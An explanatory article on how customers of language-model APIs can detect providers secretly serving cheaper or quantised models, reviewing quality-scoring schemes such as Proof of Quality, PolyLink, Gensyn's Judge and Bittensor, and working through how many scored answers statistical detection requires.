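# Can Output Quality Stand In for Proof of Computation? Detecting a Cheaper Model by Scoring Its Answers

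## Why a user cannot see which model answered

Most people and companies that use large language models pay a provider to run them. The customer picks a model by name from a price list and sends a query over the internet. The provider generates a reply on its own machines and charges by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. The customer sees the reply and the bill but cannot see which model generated the reply.

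Model substitution means serving a different, usually cheaper, model than the one the customer ordered, without telling the customer. Methods exist for proving which computation a machine performed, but they take a lot of computation or need the provider's cooperation. *Proof of Quality* (Zhang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a scheme, Proof of Quality (PoQ), in which independent assessors score each pair of query and answer, and the score determines what the provider earns. PoQ was designed for blockchain networks, where strangers supply the computing power and no central company vouches for them, but the basic idea does not depend on that setting.

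### The evidence in a single answer

In an example adapted from *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024), a hospital buys summaries of medical notes and pays the rate for the provider's most advanced model. The summary it receives is clear and correct, but a much smaller model could have written it.

Randomness is part of the reason a user cannot see which model answered. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software normally draws one at random, adds it to the text and repeats. The same model can therefore answer the same question differently each time. One summary's quality doesn't show which model wrote it, because the large model can produce a poor summary and a small model can produce a good one by chance. As Saig and colleagues point out, a provider that swaps models can expect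 the customer to blame randomness for any bad results.

Models also overlap in ability. The Chinese developer DeepSeek sells a flagship, V4 Pro, and a cheaper line called Flash. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) reports that V4 Pro beat V4.1 Flash by 42.7 to 36.8 without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but lost to it by 87.9 to 90.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where models carry out tasks on a computer's command line. Sometimes the order depends on how the same test is marked. In a comparison of office work on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, Fable 5.2 beats the cheaper Opus 5.5 on a marking rubric (66.1% to 61.2%) but narrowly loses to it on an Elo rating (1785 to 1800). Since the developers' own tests do not rank these models consistently, a user cannot rank them from one medical summary.

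Software can tell more from a text than a person can, but how much it can tell from a single answer depends heavily on which model was substituted. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which a trained classifier identified the source of a text with about 98% accuracy across different models, and about 80% between larger and smaller models of one series. They then trained classifiers to tell four models from their own quantised copies, which store the same models' numbers at lower precision. Even with 10,000 training texts per version, accuracy stayed within two percentage points of chance (50%). Where classifiers do work well, they still need labelled texts from the right candidate models, which the hospital does not have.

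Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either. When Cai and colleagues asked several models to identify themselves, the replies gave the family name and the developer, but answers about size or quantisation were correct less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction to pose as Meta's LLaMA usually made even the family name unreliable. The model name attached to the response is also weak evidence. Many customers buy through a relay, a reseller that forwards requests to the model companies, and *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the relay controls both the returned name and the invoice.

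### Forms of substitution

The simplest substitute is a smaller model from the same family, such as the version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) instead of the one with 405 billion. A provider can also serve an older release, a variant with different additional training, or another firm's model. A quantised copy is a subtler substitute because it is, in a sense, the model the customer ordered, with its parameters stored in fewer bits. Using 8 bits per parameter instead of 16 roughly halves the memory the model needs and often speeds it up.

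Researchers disagree about whether quantisation belongs on this list. Cai and colleagues count an undisclosed 8-bit copy as substitution. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) classes 8-bit weights as a benign change, like adding a system prompt (the provider's standing instructions, placed before the user's text). *API-TAIL* (2026), an auditing method, accepts providers as honest if they advertise 8-bit weights or state no precision, and analyses 4-bit providers separately. It seems right to judge providers by what they advertised, because a customer who paid for full precision and got 8 bits did not get what they paid for, even if no reader could tell the outputs apart.

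A provider can also skip running a model and instead replay a stored answer to an earlier question, copy a reply from another vendor's service such as ChatGPT, or, in the crudest case Zhang and colleagues consider, return random text. Reusing stored answers can be legitimate, since services like these normally cache answers. But Cai and colleagues describe a hostile use, in which the provider recognises well-known test questions, answers them with the genuine model or its stored answers, and answers all other questions with the cheaper one.

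Any of these can be diluted, meaning that the provider substitutes on only a fraction of the queries. If that fraction is $\rho$, the customer receives answers from a mixture:

$$P_{\text{received}} = (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{claimed}} + \rho\,P_{\text{substitute}}$$

Here each $P$ is the probability distribution over possible answers to a query. At $\rho = 0.05$, a hospital that checks one randomly chosen summary has a 95% chance of picking a genuine one, so it would usually miss the fraud even if it could perfectly identify which model wrote the summary. *API-TAIL* calls partial substitution "invisible in any single response" and treats low rates as the economically important case, because they save money while leaving most answers unchanged.

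### Disclosed rerouting

Sending a request to a different model is not deceptive in itself. In September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced that from the 14th of that month it would send every V4 Pro request to V4.1 Flash until a new Pro model arrived. A dishonest provider also substitutes a cheaper model for the one requested, but DeepSeek told its customers in advance and planned to charge them the cheaper model's rates. Customers could also object, and DeepSeek kept V4 Pro available "in response to user demand", according to its change log. It did go ahead with rerouting requests for the retired V4 Flash models, which now go to V4.1 Flash.

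A safeguard in Anthropic's Fable 5 originally moved certain requests about building AI systems to a less capable model without showing the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic made the switch visible after researchers complained in June 2026. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes full disclosure for Opus 5 and 5.5, in which the user gets a notice, sees a label naming the model that answered, and is charged for the replacement answer at that model's rates.

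### Why providers have a reason to substitute

Under per-token pricing, the provider and the customer agree on a price $p$ per token before any text is generated. The provider keeps $p - c$, where $c$ is its cost per token. The price is the same whichever model runs, but the cost depends on the provider's choice of model, which the customer cannot observe. Switching from a large model to a small one therefore earns the provider an extra $c_{\text{large}} - c_{\text{small}}$ on every token. With dilution, the gain is $\rho$ times that.

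Providers rarely publish their costs, but a relay that buys from a model company pays the list price. Anthropic charges 40 dollars per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, and its *Pricing* page lists Haiku 4.5 at 5 dollars. A relay that charges customers the Fable price but sends every request to Haiku makes 35 dollars per million output tokens, whereas it would make nothing if it used Fable as promised. If it swaps only one request in ten, and the answers are equally long, it makes 3.50 dollars per million and is much less likely to be caught.

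Economists call this moral hazard because one party takes an action that affects the other, the other cannot see it, and the payment does not depend on it. Saig and colleagues apply the term to the choice of model. A provider can also exploit the arrangement without substituting a model. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) shows that a provider can overstate the token count without altering the text, because the same string can be divided into tokens in more than one way. In its example, the model produces the answer "Tangier, Morocco" as four tokens, and the provider can bill for seven. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) found that a provider can also make answers longer with little loss of usefulness.

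Providers may not act on the incentive to cheat, and established companies have reputations to lose. The evidence of cheating is strongest for unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints (models sold through a particular service) from three such resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity.

### Two different questions

A suspicious customer might want to know whether the provider ran the model it claims to have run, or whether the answer was good. These are separate questions, though easily confused, since the claimed model sometimes writes a bad summary and a different model often writes a good one.

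Proof of computation is evidence, from cryptography or special hardware, that a specified model processed a given query. It therefore answers the first question directly.

An identity test checks statistically, from the outside, whether a batch of answers plausibly comes from the claimed model, regardless of the answers' quality. Cai and colleagues count a provider as honest if $P_{\text{received}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{claimed}}(y \mid x)$ for every prompt $x$ the customer might send, where $y$ is the answer. Honest providers can fail this condition because they choose their own sampling settings and system prompts, often without documenting them, and each choice shifts the distribution of the text. *API-TAIL* therefore tests against a set of legitimate configurations rather than just one. The model behind a listed name can also change. DeepSeek put a new version behind the label "deepseek-flash"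 in October 2026, five weeks after the previous one.

A quality score addresses the second question. A scoring rule $M$ assigns a query $q$ and a response $r$ a number $s = M(q, r)$, for instance from 0 to 10. The rule uses no information about the provider's hardware or software.

If the provider runs the claimed model with the claimed settings, the answers to a given set of queries should score about as well as that model's answers usually do, apart from chance variation. Clearly lower scores are evidence that the provider departed in some way from what the customer ordered. Good scores are much weaker evidence of which model answered, since many different models could have earned them.

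### The case for asking about quality

When Zhang and colleagues proposed PoQ, they gave three reasons for scoring the answer instead of checking the computation. The first was that customers care far more about the quality of the output than the process behind it, and will pay only for a response that satisfies them. This is mostly right for the hospital, as long as somebody can tell a satisfactory summary from one that merely reads well. It fails for a scientist who publishes measurements of a named model, because even an excellent answer from a different model invalidates the result.

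Their second reason is that quality does not simply follow computation. Larger models tend to be better, but some small, well-tuned ones outperform larger ones, so it makes more sense to reward the result than the computation. The DeepSeek scores support this. But the argument is hard to reconcile with another aim of the same paper, that a provider should never earn more by replacing a powerful model with a weaker one. Both can hold only where the weaker model's lower scores reduce the provider's pay by more than it saves on computing. Where a cheap model scores as well as an expensive one, paying by score makes the cheap one more profitable. PoQ's supporters can reasonably call that efficient, but a customer who ordered the expensive model by name may object to receiving a different one.

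The last reason is that scoring an answer takes far less computation than generating one. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model with millions of parameters can judge an answer from a model with billions. *Design and Evaluation of Cost-Aware PoQ for Decentralized LLM Inference* (2025) puts the difference in computation at orders of magnitude, which makes it practical to have several assessors score every answer. *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (2026) makes a more modest case, presenting PoQ as a practical compromise while cryptographic proofs still require too much computation for large models. But the saving is worthwhile only if the scoring model can recognise a bad answer. Saig and colleagues observe that moral hazard is most prevalent where the task is intricate and evaluation is hard. Their example is medical summaries, which a small scoring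 model may well struggle to judge.

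## The Proof of Quality protocol, step by step

In May 2024, Zhang and colleagues turned the idea of paying by quality into a protocol called PQML, which handles only text. For each query, one provider generates an answer, several assessors score it with a much smaller model, and the network combines their scores into a single consensus score. The provider earns more when the consensus score is higher, and each assessor earns more when its own score is closer to the average.

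### One query through PQML

Suppose a user asks why bread dough rises. The network sends the query to a provider, who answers, "Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps as bubbles." The assessors receive only the query and this response.

Each assessor then runs the same scoring model, a cross-encoder. This is a small language model that takes the query and the answer as one string and returns one number, which lets it relate words in the answer to words in the question. Developers commonly use cross-encoders to filter search results. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where others had trained them on questions paired with relevant documents. The number therefore mostly reflects how well the answer fits the question, and PQML treats it as a measure of how good the answer is.

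A cross-encoder should always give the same score for the same input, because it does not draw tokens at random as a chat model does, so honest assessors should agree exactly. Suppose three assessors ($k = 3$) give scores from 0 to 10. Two of them run the model and get 7.8. The third makes up a score of 6.6 to save computation.

If the first two posted their scores openly, the third could simply copy them. PQML prevents this with encryption in two phases, much like an auction with sealed bids. Each assessor generates a pair of keys, encrypts its score with one of them, and writes the result to a shared file that everyone can read but nobody can alter. The assessors keep the other key to themselves until the file holds $k$ encrypted scores, and only then publish it. Anyone can now decrypt all the scores and compute the average:

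$$\frac{7.8 + 7.8 + 6.6}{3} = 7.4$$

The made-up score lowers the provider's score by 0.4 points for a good answer. This is more than the 0.3-point gap between GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B in Zhang and colleagues' test, even though Mixtral was much weaker when GPT-4 did the marking. Taking the median instead would have left the consensus score at 7.8.

### Why the assessors repeat each other's work

PQML replaces trust in the provider's computation with trust in the assessors'. Zhang and colleagues require a quality measure to be light enough to run in milliseconds on ordinary processors, robust enough to separate good responses from bad ones even while people are trying to fool it, and easy to deploy across a network of independent machines.

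But a good measure is of little use if an assessor only pretends to run it. Zhang and colleagues considered having each assessor prove that it ran the scorer correctly, using the same kinds of methods that serve as proof of computation for a large model. This is much easier for a small scorer, but they judged that no existing cryptographic method was efficient enough for a suitable one. They instead chose to have several assessors repeat the calculation independently and combine the results.

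Repeating the scoring is practical because the scorers are fast. The largest cross-encoder that Zhang and colleagues timed, a 1.7-gigabyte model, scored 1,666 query-response pairs a second on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor and 48 a second on a CPU. The smallest scored 8,256 a second on the A100 and 241 on the CPU. They measured these rates in batches of 1,000 pairs, which is far more efficient than scoring pairs one at a time, so a query scored alone would not reach them.

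To test whether scores track quality, Zhang and colleagues used a sentence transformer based on DistilRoBERTa, which is not the model they timed. The paper therefore doesn't provide evidence of both lightness and robustness for any single scorer.

To measure how long consensus takes, they simulated a network with 10 providers, 30 assessors and one management node that handed out the work. They replaced the blockchain with Kafka, a system for passing and logging messages between servers. According to their chart, consensus took about 50 milliseconds, including about 30 for scoring, as $k$ varied from 1 to 30. The time hardly grew with $k$ because the assessors work in parallel.

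In the text, however, Zhang and colleagues write that almost every assessor finished "within 35 seconds". This is probably a slip for 35 milliseconds, since 35 seconds would be about a thousand times longer than the scoring time in the chart. In the conclusion they promise consensus "within a few seconds on blockchains". They acknowledge that Kafka is usually much faster than a blockchain and call the extra delay predictable, but they did not measure it. The simulation does support the claim that scoring would not be the bottleneck.

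### Who gets to score

PQML gives each job to more than $k$ assessors and counts only the first $k$ encrypted scores to arrive, so one broken connection doesn't hold up the result. If a fourth assessor had also scored the bread answer but its score had arrived late, the network would have ignored the score and paid the assessor nothing. But paying only the first $k$ makes assessors compete on speed, and one that makes up a number can finish sooner than one that runs the model.

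Zhang and colleagues considered drawing assessors at random, but found that generating random numbers that everyone can verify usually takes too many resources on a blockchain. They instead rank the nodes by a quantity called energy, which works roughly like a place in a queue. A new node starts with zero energy and gains one unit per round. The network gives the next query to the provider with the most energy, and assigns the scoring to the $k$ assessors with the most energy in a separate pool. Ties go to the node that joined earlier. A node's energy returns to zero after it finishes a job.

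Nodes that perform well gain energy 50% faster, so they reach 30 units in 20 rounds instead of 30 rounds. A node that has waited longer than a set time gets a temporary boost, so that the good performers cannot exclude it indefinitely.

This takes little computation and is reasonably fair, but it is predictable. Anyone who can see the energy values can work out which assessors will score the next query, and a provider who knows its assessors beforehand has time to approach them.

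### Changes to the scorer

Most later work on PoQ keeps this outline but changes the scoring. *Design and Evaluation of Cost-Aware PoQ for Decentralized LLM Inference* gives every provider and assessor a cost between 0 and 1, and makes rewards depend on cost as well as quality. *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* replaces the single score with a composite of several measures, including text structure, fit to the query and agreement between assessors. A live network normally has no reference answer, a known good response to compare with, so *PoQ-Judge* (2026) trains small models to rate a query-output pair without one. One of these models has only 22 million parameters, which makes it light enough to meet PQML's requirement.

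### PolyLink: adding a large judge

In *PolyLink*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) combined a cross-encoder with a judge model, a large language model that scores other models' answers. Their platform runs models on graphics cards and laptops that participants contribute, and they deployed it on 20 devices in Hong Kong, Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Kanazawa.

PolyLink scores a provider over a period of time, called an epoch, instead of settling each query separately. A cross-encoder scores every batch of answers. At one random moment in the epoch, the assessors also send an answer to the judge model, with instructions to rate it from 1 for nonsense to 5 for completely correct. The final score is a weighted average:

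$$s_{\text{final}} = \lambda\, s_{\text{judge}} + (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{cross}}$$

The judge's verdict gets the larger weight. Using the judge only occasionally limits the cost, and the provider cannot save its best work for the judge because it cannot predict when the judge will be used. But a single spot check per epoch offers little protection against dilution, since it will usually land on a genuine answer.

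Liu and colleagues tested both scorers on 50 true and 50 false responses. The cross-encoder caught 33 of the false ones and wrongly flagged one true response, while the judge model caught 49 and wrongly flagged six. The judge's 12% false-alarm rate would be hard on honest providers if a single flag cost them money. The examples came from a collection of ChatGPT conversations, so the test gives little evidence about whether either scorer could tell a model from its own quantised copy.

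Liu and colleagues' security argument assumes that low precision ruins the answers. They reason that a provider who keeps running a low-precision model will earn nothing, because its score will be close to zero. But a well-made quantised copy can answer almost as well as the original, and the provider would then earn almost as much.

PolyLink also changes how the network picks and penalizes assessors. At the start of each epoch, every candidate feeds its secret key and recent blockchain data into a verifiable random function, which produces a number that the candidate cannot choose but others can check. A public rule determines from this number whether the candidate joins the committee. Unlike PQML's queue, the committee is therefore unpredictable to outsiders. The median of the committee's scores becomes the consensus score, and an assessor whose score is too far from it loses part of its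 deposit.

The pay rule works against these safeguards because the assessors as a group earn more by marking harshly. If $\alpha$ is the provider's score, from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is the share of the reward set aside for assessors, the provider receives $\alpha(1-\beta)$ of the reward and the assessors share the rest. Liu and colleagues set $\beta = 0.3$ in their experiments, so a perfect score gives the provider 70% and the assessors 30%, but a score of 0.5 gives the provider 35% and the assessors 65%. The risk of losing a deposit deters one assessor from straying from the median, but it does not deter a whole committee from lowering its scores together. The design assumes that fewer than a third of the assessors are malicious, which Liu and colleagues admit may not hold in practice, and the other assessors have the same incentive to mark harshly.

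### Gensyn's Judge: checking the scorer

Others have returned to an option that Zhang and colleagues set aside, checking that the assessor really ran the scorer. Gensyn, a company building a network for decentralised machine learning, introduced a system called Judge to do this on 27 August 2025. In *Introducing Judge*, Gensyn objects that most judge models are available only through closed services such as GPT-5, whose owners can change them without telling users, so nobody can reliably reproduce a verdict.

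Judge relies on a checking method called Verde, which Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes. Two parties run the same model on the same input. If their outputs match, the result stands. Otherwise, a referee searches for the first operation on which the two runs disagree. Both parties have already committed to their intermediate results with cryptographic fingerprints, so neither can change them during the dispute. The referee compares the runs at the halfway point, then keeps halving the part that contains the first disagreement until one operation is left. For a run of a million operations, this takes about 20 comparisons. The referee then carries out that operation itself to see who was wrong.

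The method needs at least one honest party, and it needs honest runs to match exactly. Honest runs can differ because computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Gensyn's *Introducing REE* explains that graphics processors gain speed by not fixing the order. Gensyn's software fixes the order so that different machines produce identical results, but it runs somewhat slower as a result.

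In the bread example, a referee using Verde could show that 6.6 did not come from the scoring model. The network could then discard that score and keep 7.8, so the made-up number would not pull down the average. Verde needs duplicate runs, but these would add little extra work because PQML already has several assessors running the same scoring model. However, Verde checks only whether the assessor ran the model faithfully. Gensyn states explicitly that Verde does not guarantee a correct output, and a poor scoring model would still give poor scores when run correctly.

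Judge is better seen as a component that a PoQ network could adopt, since Gensyn has not used it to pay providers for answering customers' queries. Its first use was in a game where models bet on the answers to reasoning problems. Gensyn's *What is Delphi?* describes a market closer to PoQ, in which a judge model scored competing models over several rounds and people who had backed the winner were paid.

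Delphi has since become a general prediction market, and Gensyn's *Overview* of its test network no longer lists Judge. A verifiable judge is now optional. According to Gensyn's *Settling a Market*, the creator of a market can either paste in the reply of a cloud-hosted model such as GPT-5.3, the kind of closed judge Gensyn had criticised, or run an open model and paste in a receipt that others can check by repeating the run. The closed models can look up information themselves, but the reproducible ones have no internet access, so the creator must collect the evidence and add it to the prompt. Others can then use the receipt to check that the model reached its verdict from that evidence, but not that the creator picked the evidence fairly.

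### Networks that already pay by score

Bittensor is a live blockchain network that pays providers according to assessors' scores, though it is not based on PQML. It is divided into subnets, each for a particular kind of work, where assessors rate each provider's work overall instead of each answer. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* describes how the network combines these ratings. Each assessor's vote counts in proportion to its stake, the amount of the network's currency behind it, and the consensus rating is the highest one that at least half of the stake supports.

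Suppose three assessors hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and rate a provider at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Assessors with 60% of the stake gave at least 0.5, but only those with 25% gave 0.9, so the consensus is 0.5 and the network lowers the 0.9 to 0.5. The assessor who gave 0.9 can also lose part of its reward. Providers and assessors normally split the payout equally. As in PQML, providers earn more for higher ratings, and assessors do better when they agree with the majority.

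Bittensor can also hide ratings until it is too late to copy them. In PQML's version, the last assessor to release its key can first decrypt everyone else's score, and Zhang and colleagues describe no penalty for then withholding the key. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* reports that earlier versions of its system had the same weakness, because assessors could wait for the others to reveal their ratings and then decide whether revealing their own would help or hurt their standing. The current version uses time-lock encryption, in which an outside network called Drand publishes the necessary key on a schedule. The ratings then open automatically, and nobody, including the assessor who submitted them, can open them early or withhold them. By default, they stay hidden for one of Bittensor's payment cycles, typically 361 blocks.

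DGrid, a gateway that forwards requests to more than 200 models, is a closer match to the problem of model substitution. It has its own mechanism called Proof of Quality, intended to detect replaced or quietly degraded models. By the end of July 2026, 96 of its models had at least two possible providers, so a bad score could in principle send a customer's request to another provider. *DGrid's AI Routing Experiment*, an analysis by the blockchain security firm CertiK, nevertheless concluded that the evidence supports "a technical experiment, not a production conclusion". DGrid has published code, data and test results, but no public figures show what share of live requests it checks, how often it finds a problem or raises a false alarm, or how often a score changes which provider gets the work.

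## Detecting a cheaper model from noisy scores

The average score over many answers is much better evidence of which model wrote them than a single score, because random variation in the scores mostly cancels out. How many answers a checker needs depends on how far apart the two models' average scores are and how much scores vary from one answer to the next.

### How many answers it takes

Suppose a network scores the claimed model's answers to a large, typical set of queries. The scores have a mean $\mu_1$ and a standard deviation (SD) $s_1$, which measures how widely they spread around the mean. The substitute's scores have mean $\mu_2$ and SD $s_2$. The score gap is $\Delta = \mu_1 - \mu_2$.

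Two models' scores can overlap even when their averages clearly differ. In the PQML test, the cross-encoder gave GPT-4 an average score of 7.89 (SD 0.40) and Mixtral 8x7B an average of 7.59 (SD 0.47). If the scores are normally distributed, a random GPT-4 answer scores higher than a random Mixtral answer only about 69% of the time.

Cai and colleagues treat detection as a hypothesis test. The checker assumes that the provider is honest, and rejects that assumption only if an honest provider would rarely produce data like those observed. Cai and colleagues apply the test to the whole distribution of the text, but it also works for average scores. The checker can raise a false alarm by flagging an honest provider, or it can miss a real substitution. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a real substitution.

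Say the checker scores $n$ answers from the provider and $n$ from a trusted copy of the claimed model, then subtracts the provider's average from the trusted copy's. The average of $n$ independent scores has variance $s^2/n$, and the variances of the two averages add, so the typical chance error in the difference (its standard error) is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{n}}$$

The checker flags the provider if the difference exceeds $z_a$ standard errors. For a 5% false-alarm rate, $z_a = 1.645$, because chance alone produces a difference that large only 5% of the time. If the provider did substitute, the difference will centre on $\Delta$ instead of zero. To catch the substitution 80% of the time, $\Delta$ must lie another $z_b = 0.842$ standard errors above the threshold. So $\Delta = (z_a + z_b)\,SE$, and solving for $n$ gives

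$$n = \frac{(z_a + z_b)^2\,(s_1^2 + s_2^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

With these error rates, the first factor is 6.18. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives a more general version for comparing two language models. Its test is two-sided because either model might be better, which raises the factor to 7.85. A customer who suspects a cheaper model only needs to look for lower scores, so a one-sided test is enough.

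The gap matters most because the formula squares it, so halving the gap quadruples the number of answers needed. The error rates matter less. A 5% significance level and 80% power are fairly lenient, since one honest provider in twenty fails and one cheat in five passes. Tightening them to 1% and 95% multiplies $n$ by about two and a half. A network with a huge stock of the claimed model's scores on similar queries can estimate $\mu_1$ almost exactly, so it can drop $s_1^2$ and needs roughly half as many answers.

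### The sum for PQML's models

Zhang and colleagues ran their test in 2024, with models that are now several generations old. They asked five models 100 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and scored the answers with a cross-encoder and with GPT-4 as a judge. The table applies the formula to the average scores, with GPT-4 as the claimed model.

| Model | Cross-encoder score (SD) | Answers needed | GPT-4 judge's score (SD) | Answers needed |
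|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.89 (0.40) | – | 9.24 (0.83) | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.59 (0.47) | 27 | 6.97 (2.11) | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.73 (0.50) | 100 | 7.70 (2.15) | 14 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.81 (0.47) | 370 | 7.33 (2.69) | 14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.88 (0.53) | 27,000 | 9.04 (1.30) | 370 |

For Mixtral, the cross-encoder's gap is 0.30 and the squared SDs add up to 0.381, so $n = 6.18 \times 0.381 / 0.09$, or about 27 answers. The gap for GPT-3.5 is thirty times smaller, so detection takes about a thousand times as many answers. Zhang and colleagues call the spread in their results a variance but write it with a ± sign, which normally indicates an SD. If the figures are variances, detection with the cross-encoder takes about twice as many answers in every row.

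The GPT-4 judge needs far fewer answers because it scores the models much further apart, even though its scores vary more. However, it was scoring its own answers, and Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to a bias towards them. A large gap helps to detect substitution whether or not it reflects real quality.

These numbers are rough because 100 questions are too few to measure the gaps precisely. The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the cross-encoder is 0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.13. Detection might therefore take as few as 140 answers, or GPT-3.5 might score higher than GPT-4, in which case no number of answers would reveal the substitution. Zhang and colleagues write that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 "significantly outperform the other models". A simple comparison of the averages doesn't support this for Llama, whose gap of 0.08 from GPT-4 is also within the margin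 of error.

Further down the table, Mistral 7B outscores Mixtral 8x7B on both measures, even though Mixtral is a much larger model from the same company. A provider that sold Mixtral and secretly ran Mistral 7B would raise its cross-encoder score by 0.14 points. A test that flags low scores would almost never catch this provider, and a payment rule that rewards high scores would pay it more.

The choice of models may explain the odd order. Zhang and colleagues' footnotes link to the base versions of Mistral, Mixtral and Llama, which were trained to continue text but not to act as chat assistants. If the test used those versions, it compared two finished commercial services with three base models. The gaps between GPT-4 and the open models would then probably be larger than the gaps between finished chat models, and a real network would need more answers than the table suggests.

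### The sum for a 2026 pair

In November 2026, OpenAI released two sibling models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. Astra costs $40 per million output tokens and Sol costs $10, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), so a relay would have a strong incentive to sell Astra and deliver Sol.

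Sol scores 57 on the Intelligence Index, a weighted combination of tests. Astra is 5 points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis (2026) had put at 57 in October, so Astra scores 62. The index is not a single test with right and wrong answers, but treating it as one gives a rough idea of the numbers. If a model passes a share $p$ of its tasks, the variance of a pass/fail score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.236 for Astra and 0.245 for Sol. The gap is 0.05, so

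$$n = \frac{6.18 \times (0.236 + 0.245)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}200$$

This is probably optimistic for ordinary queries, since the index consists of difficult tasks that separate strong models from weaker ones. The gap can also nearly disappear on difficult tasks. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that Sol came within half a point of Astra, at about a fifth of the cost, on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test graded on whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. If both models pass about half the tasks, detecting a half-point gap takes around 124,000 answers.

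The cheaper model, Sol, does better than Astra on one measure. Artificial Analysis tested how often each model guesses when it does not know a fact, and found that Sol guessed 55% of the time and Astra 59%. Substituting Sol for Astra would therefore raise the score on a quality measure that mainly penalised guessing.

### Dilution

If the provider swaps a random fraction $\rho$ of its answers instead of all of them, its average score falls by only $\rho\Delta$, and the test needs about $1/\rho^2$ times as many answers. For example, swapping one answer in ten makes the gap ten times smaller and requires roughly a hundred times as many answers.

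With GPT-4 as the claimed model and the cross-encoder as scorer, detecting Mixtral at $\rho = 0.1$ takes about 2,300 answers instead of 27, and detecting Llama takes about 32,000 instead of 370. Both increases are slightly less than a hundredfold because most of the provider's answers now come from GPT-4, whose scores vary less. For Astra and Sol, the number of answers needed rises from 1,200 to almost 120,000.

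Dilution also lets the provider substitute more answers in total before the checker has enough data to detect it. A provider that always runs Mixtral delivers about 27 substituted answers by that point. One that runs it a tenth of the time delivers about 230, because the checker then needs about 2,300 answers. Diluting therefore saves the provider less money per query on average, but more in total before detection.

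The formula also assumes that the provider chooses at random which queries to send to the cheaper model, but a provider could choose those the cheaper model answers well. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, had a judge model rate answers from 1 to 7. A 3-bit copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, lost 1.11 points on hard mathematics and programming problems but only 0.09 on arithmetic word problems. A provider that sent only the arithmetic problems to the 3-bit copy would barely affect its average score.

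A busy network can still collect large samples, because scoring takes little compute. A provider that answers a million queries a day produces 32,000 answers in about 45 minutes. But at $\rho = 0.1$, the Llama swap lowers the average by only 0.008 points on a ten-point scale. If customers ask slightly harder questions on Tuesday than on Monday, an honest provider's average could easily fall by more than that. With samples this large, the checker's main problem is ruling out other causes of a change in scores.

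### Where the noise comes from

A score depends on more than the model. For query $i$ and assessor $j$, it can be written as

$$s_{ij} = \mu + q_i + g_i + a_{ij} + b$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's true average. The term $q_i$ is the effect of the query's difficulty, $g_i$ is the luck of that particular answer, $a_{ij}$ is the assessor's own random error, and $b$ is a bias that all the assessors share. If $k$ assessors score each of $n$ answers, the variance of the average is

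$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_g^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{nk}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the matching term. More queries reduce all three kinds of random noise. More assessors reduce only $\sigma_a^2$. The bias $b$ does not appear in the variance because it is the same in every score, so neither more queries nor more assessors will reduce it.

Miller works through a simple case, an exam of pass/fail questions where the model's chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Difficulty then contributes a variance of 1/12 and luck contributes 1/6, so two thirds of the total variance comes from luck. Asking each question twice and averaging the results cuts the total by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. More repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance from difficulty remains.

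An auditor can repeat questions like this, but customers usually ask each question only once. Cai and colleagues warn that repeated prompts can also alert a provider to the test, and it could then switch to the genuine model.

Extra queries help less if they are related. A hospital might ask twenty questions about one patient's notes, and if the notes are confusing, all twenty answers may be worse. Miller measured this effect with Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The correct standard error was about three times what it would be if the questions were independent, so the test needs about nine times as many questions to be as precise. SQuAD also has several questions per passage, but Zhang and colleagues drew each of their 100 questions from a different category, which should largely avoid the problem.

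Judge models add noise of their own, because they can give the same text different scores. When Kaplan's judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the same answers twice, the two scores matched about 85% of the time and almost never differed by more than one point. Judges seem less consistent when they pick the better of two answers. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Yagubyan that repeated each comparison fifty times and found that the preferred answer flipped in 13.6% of trials on average.

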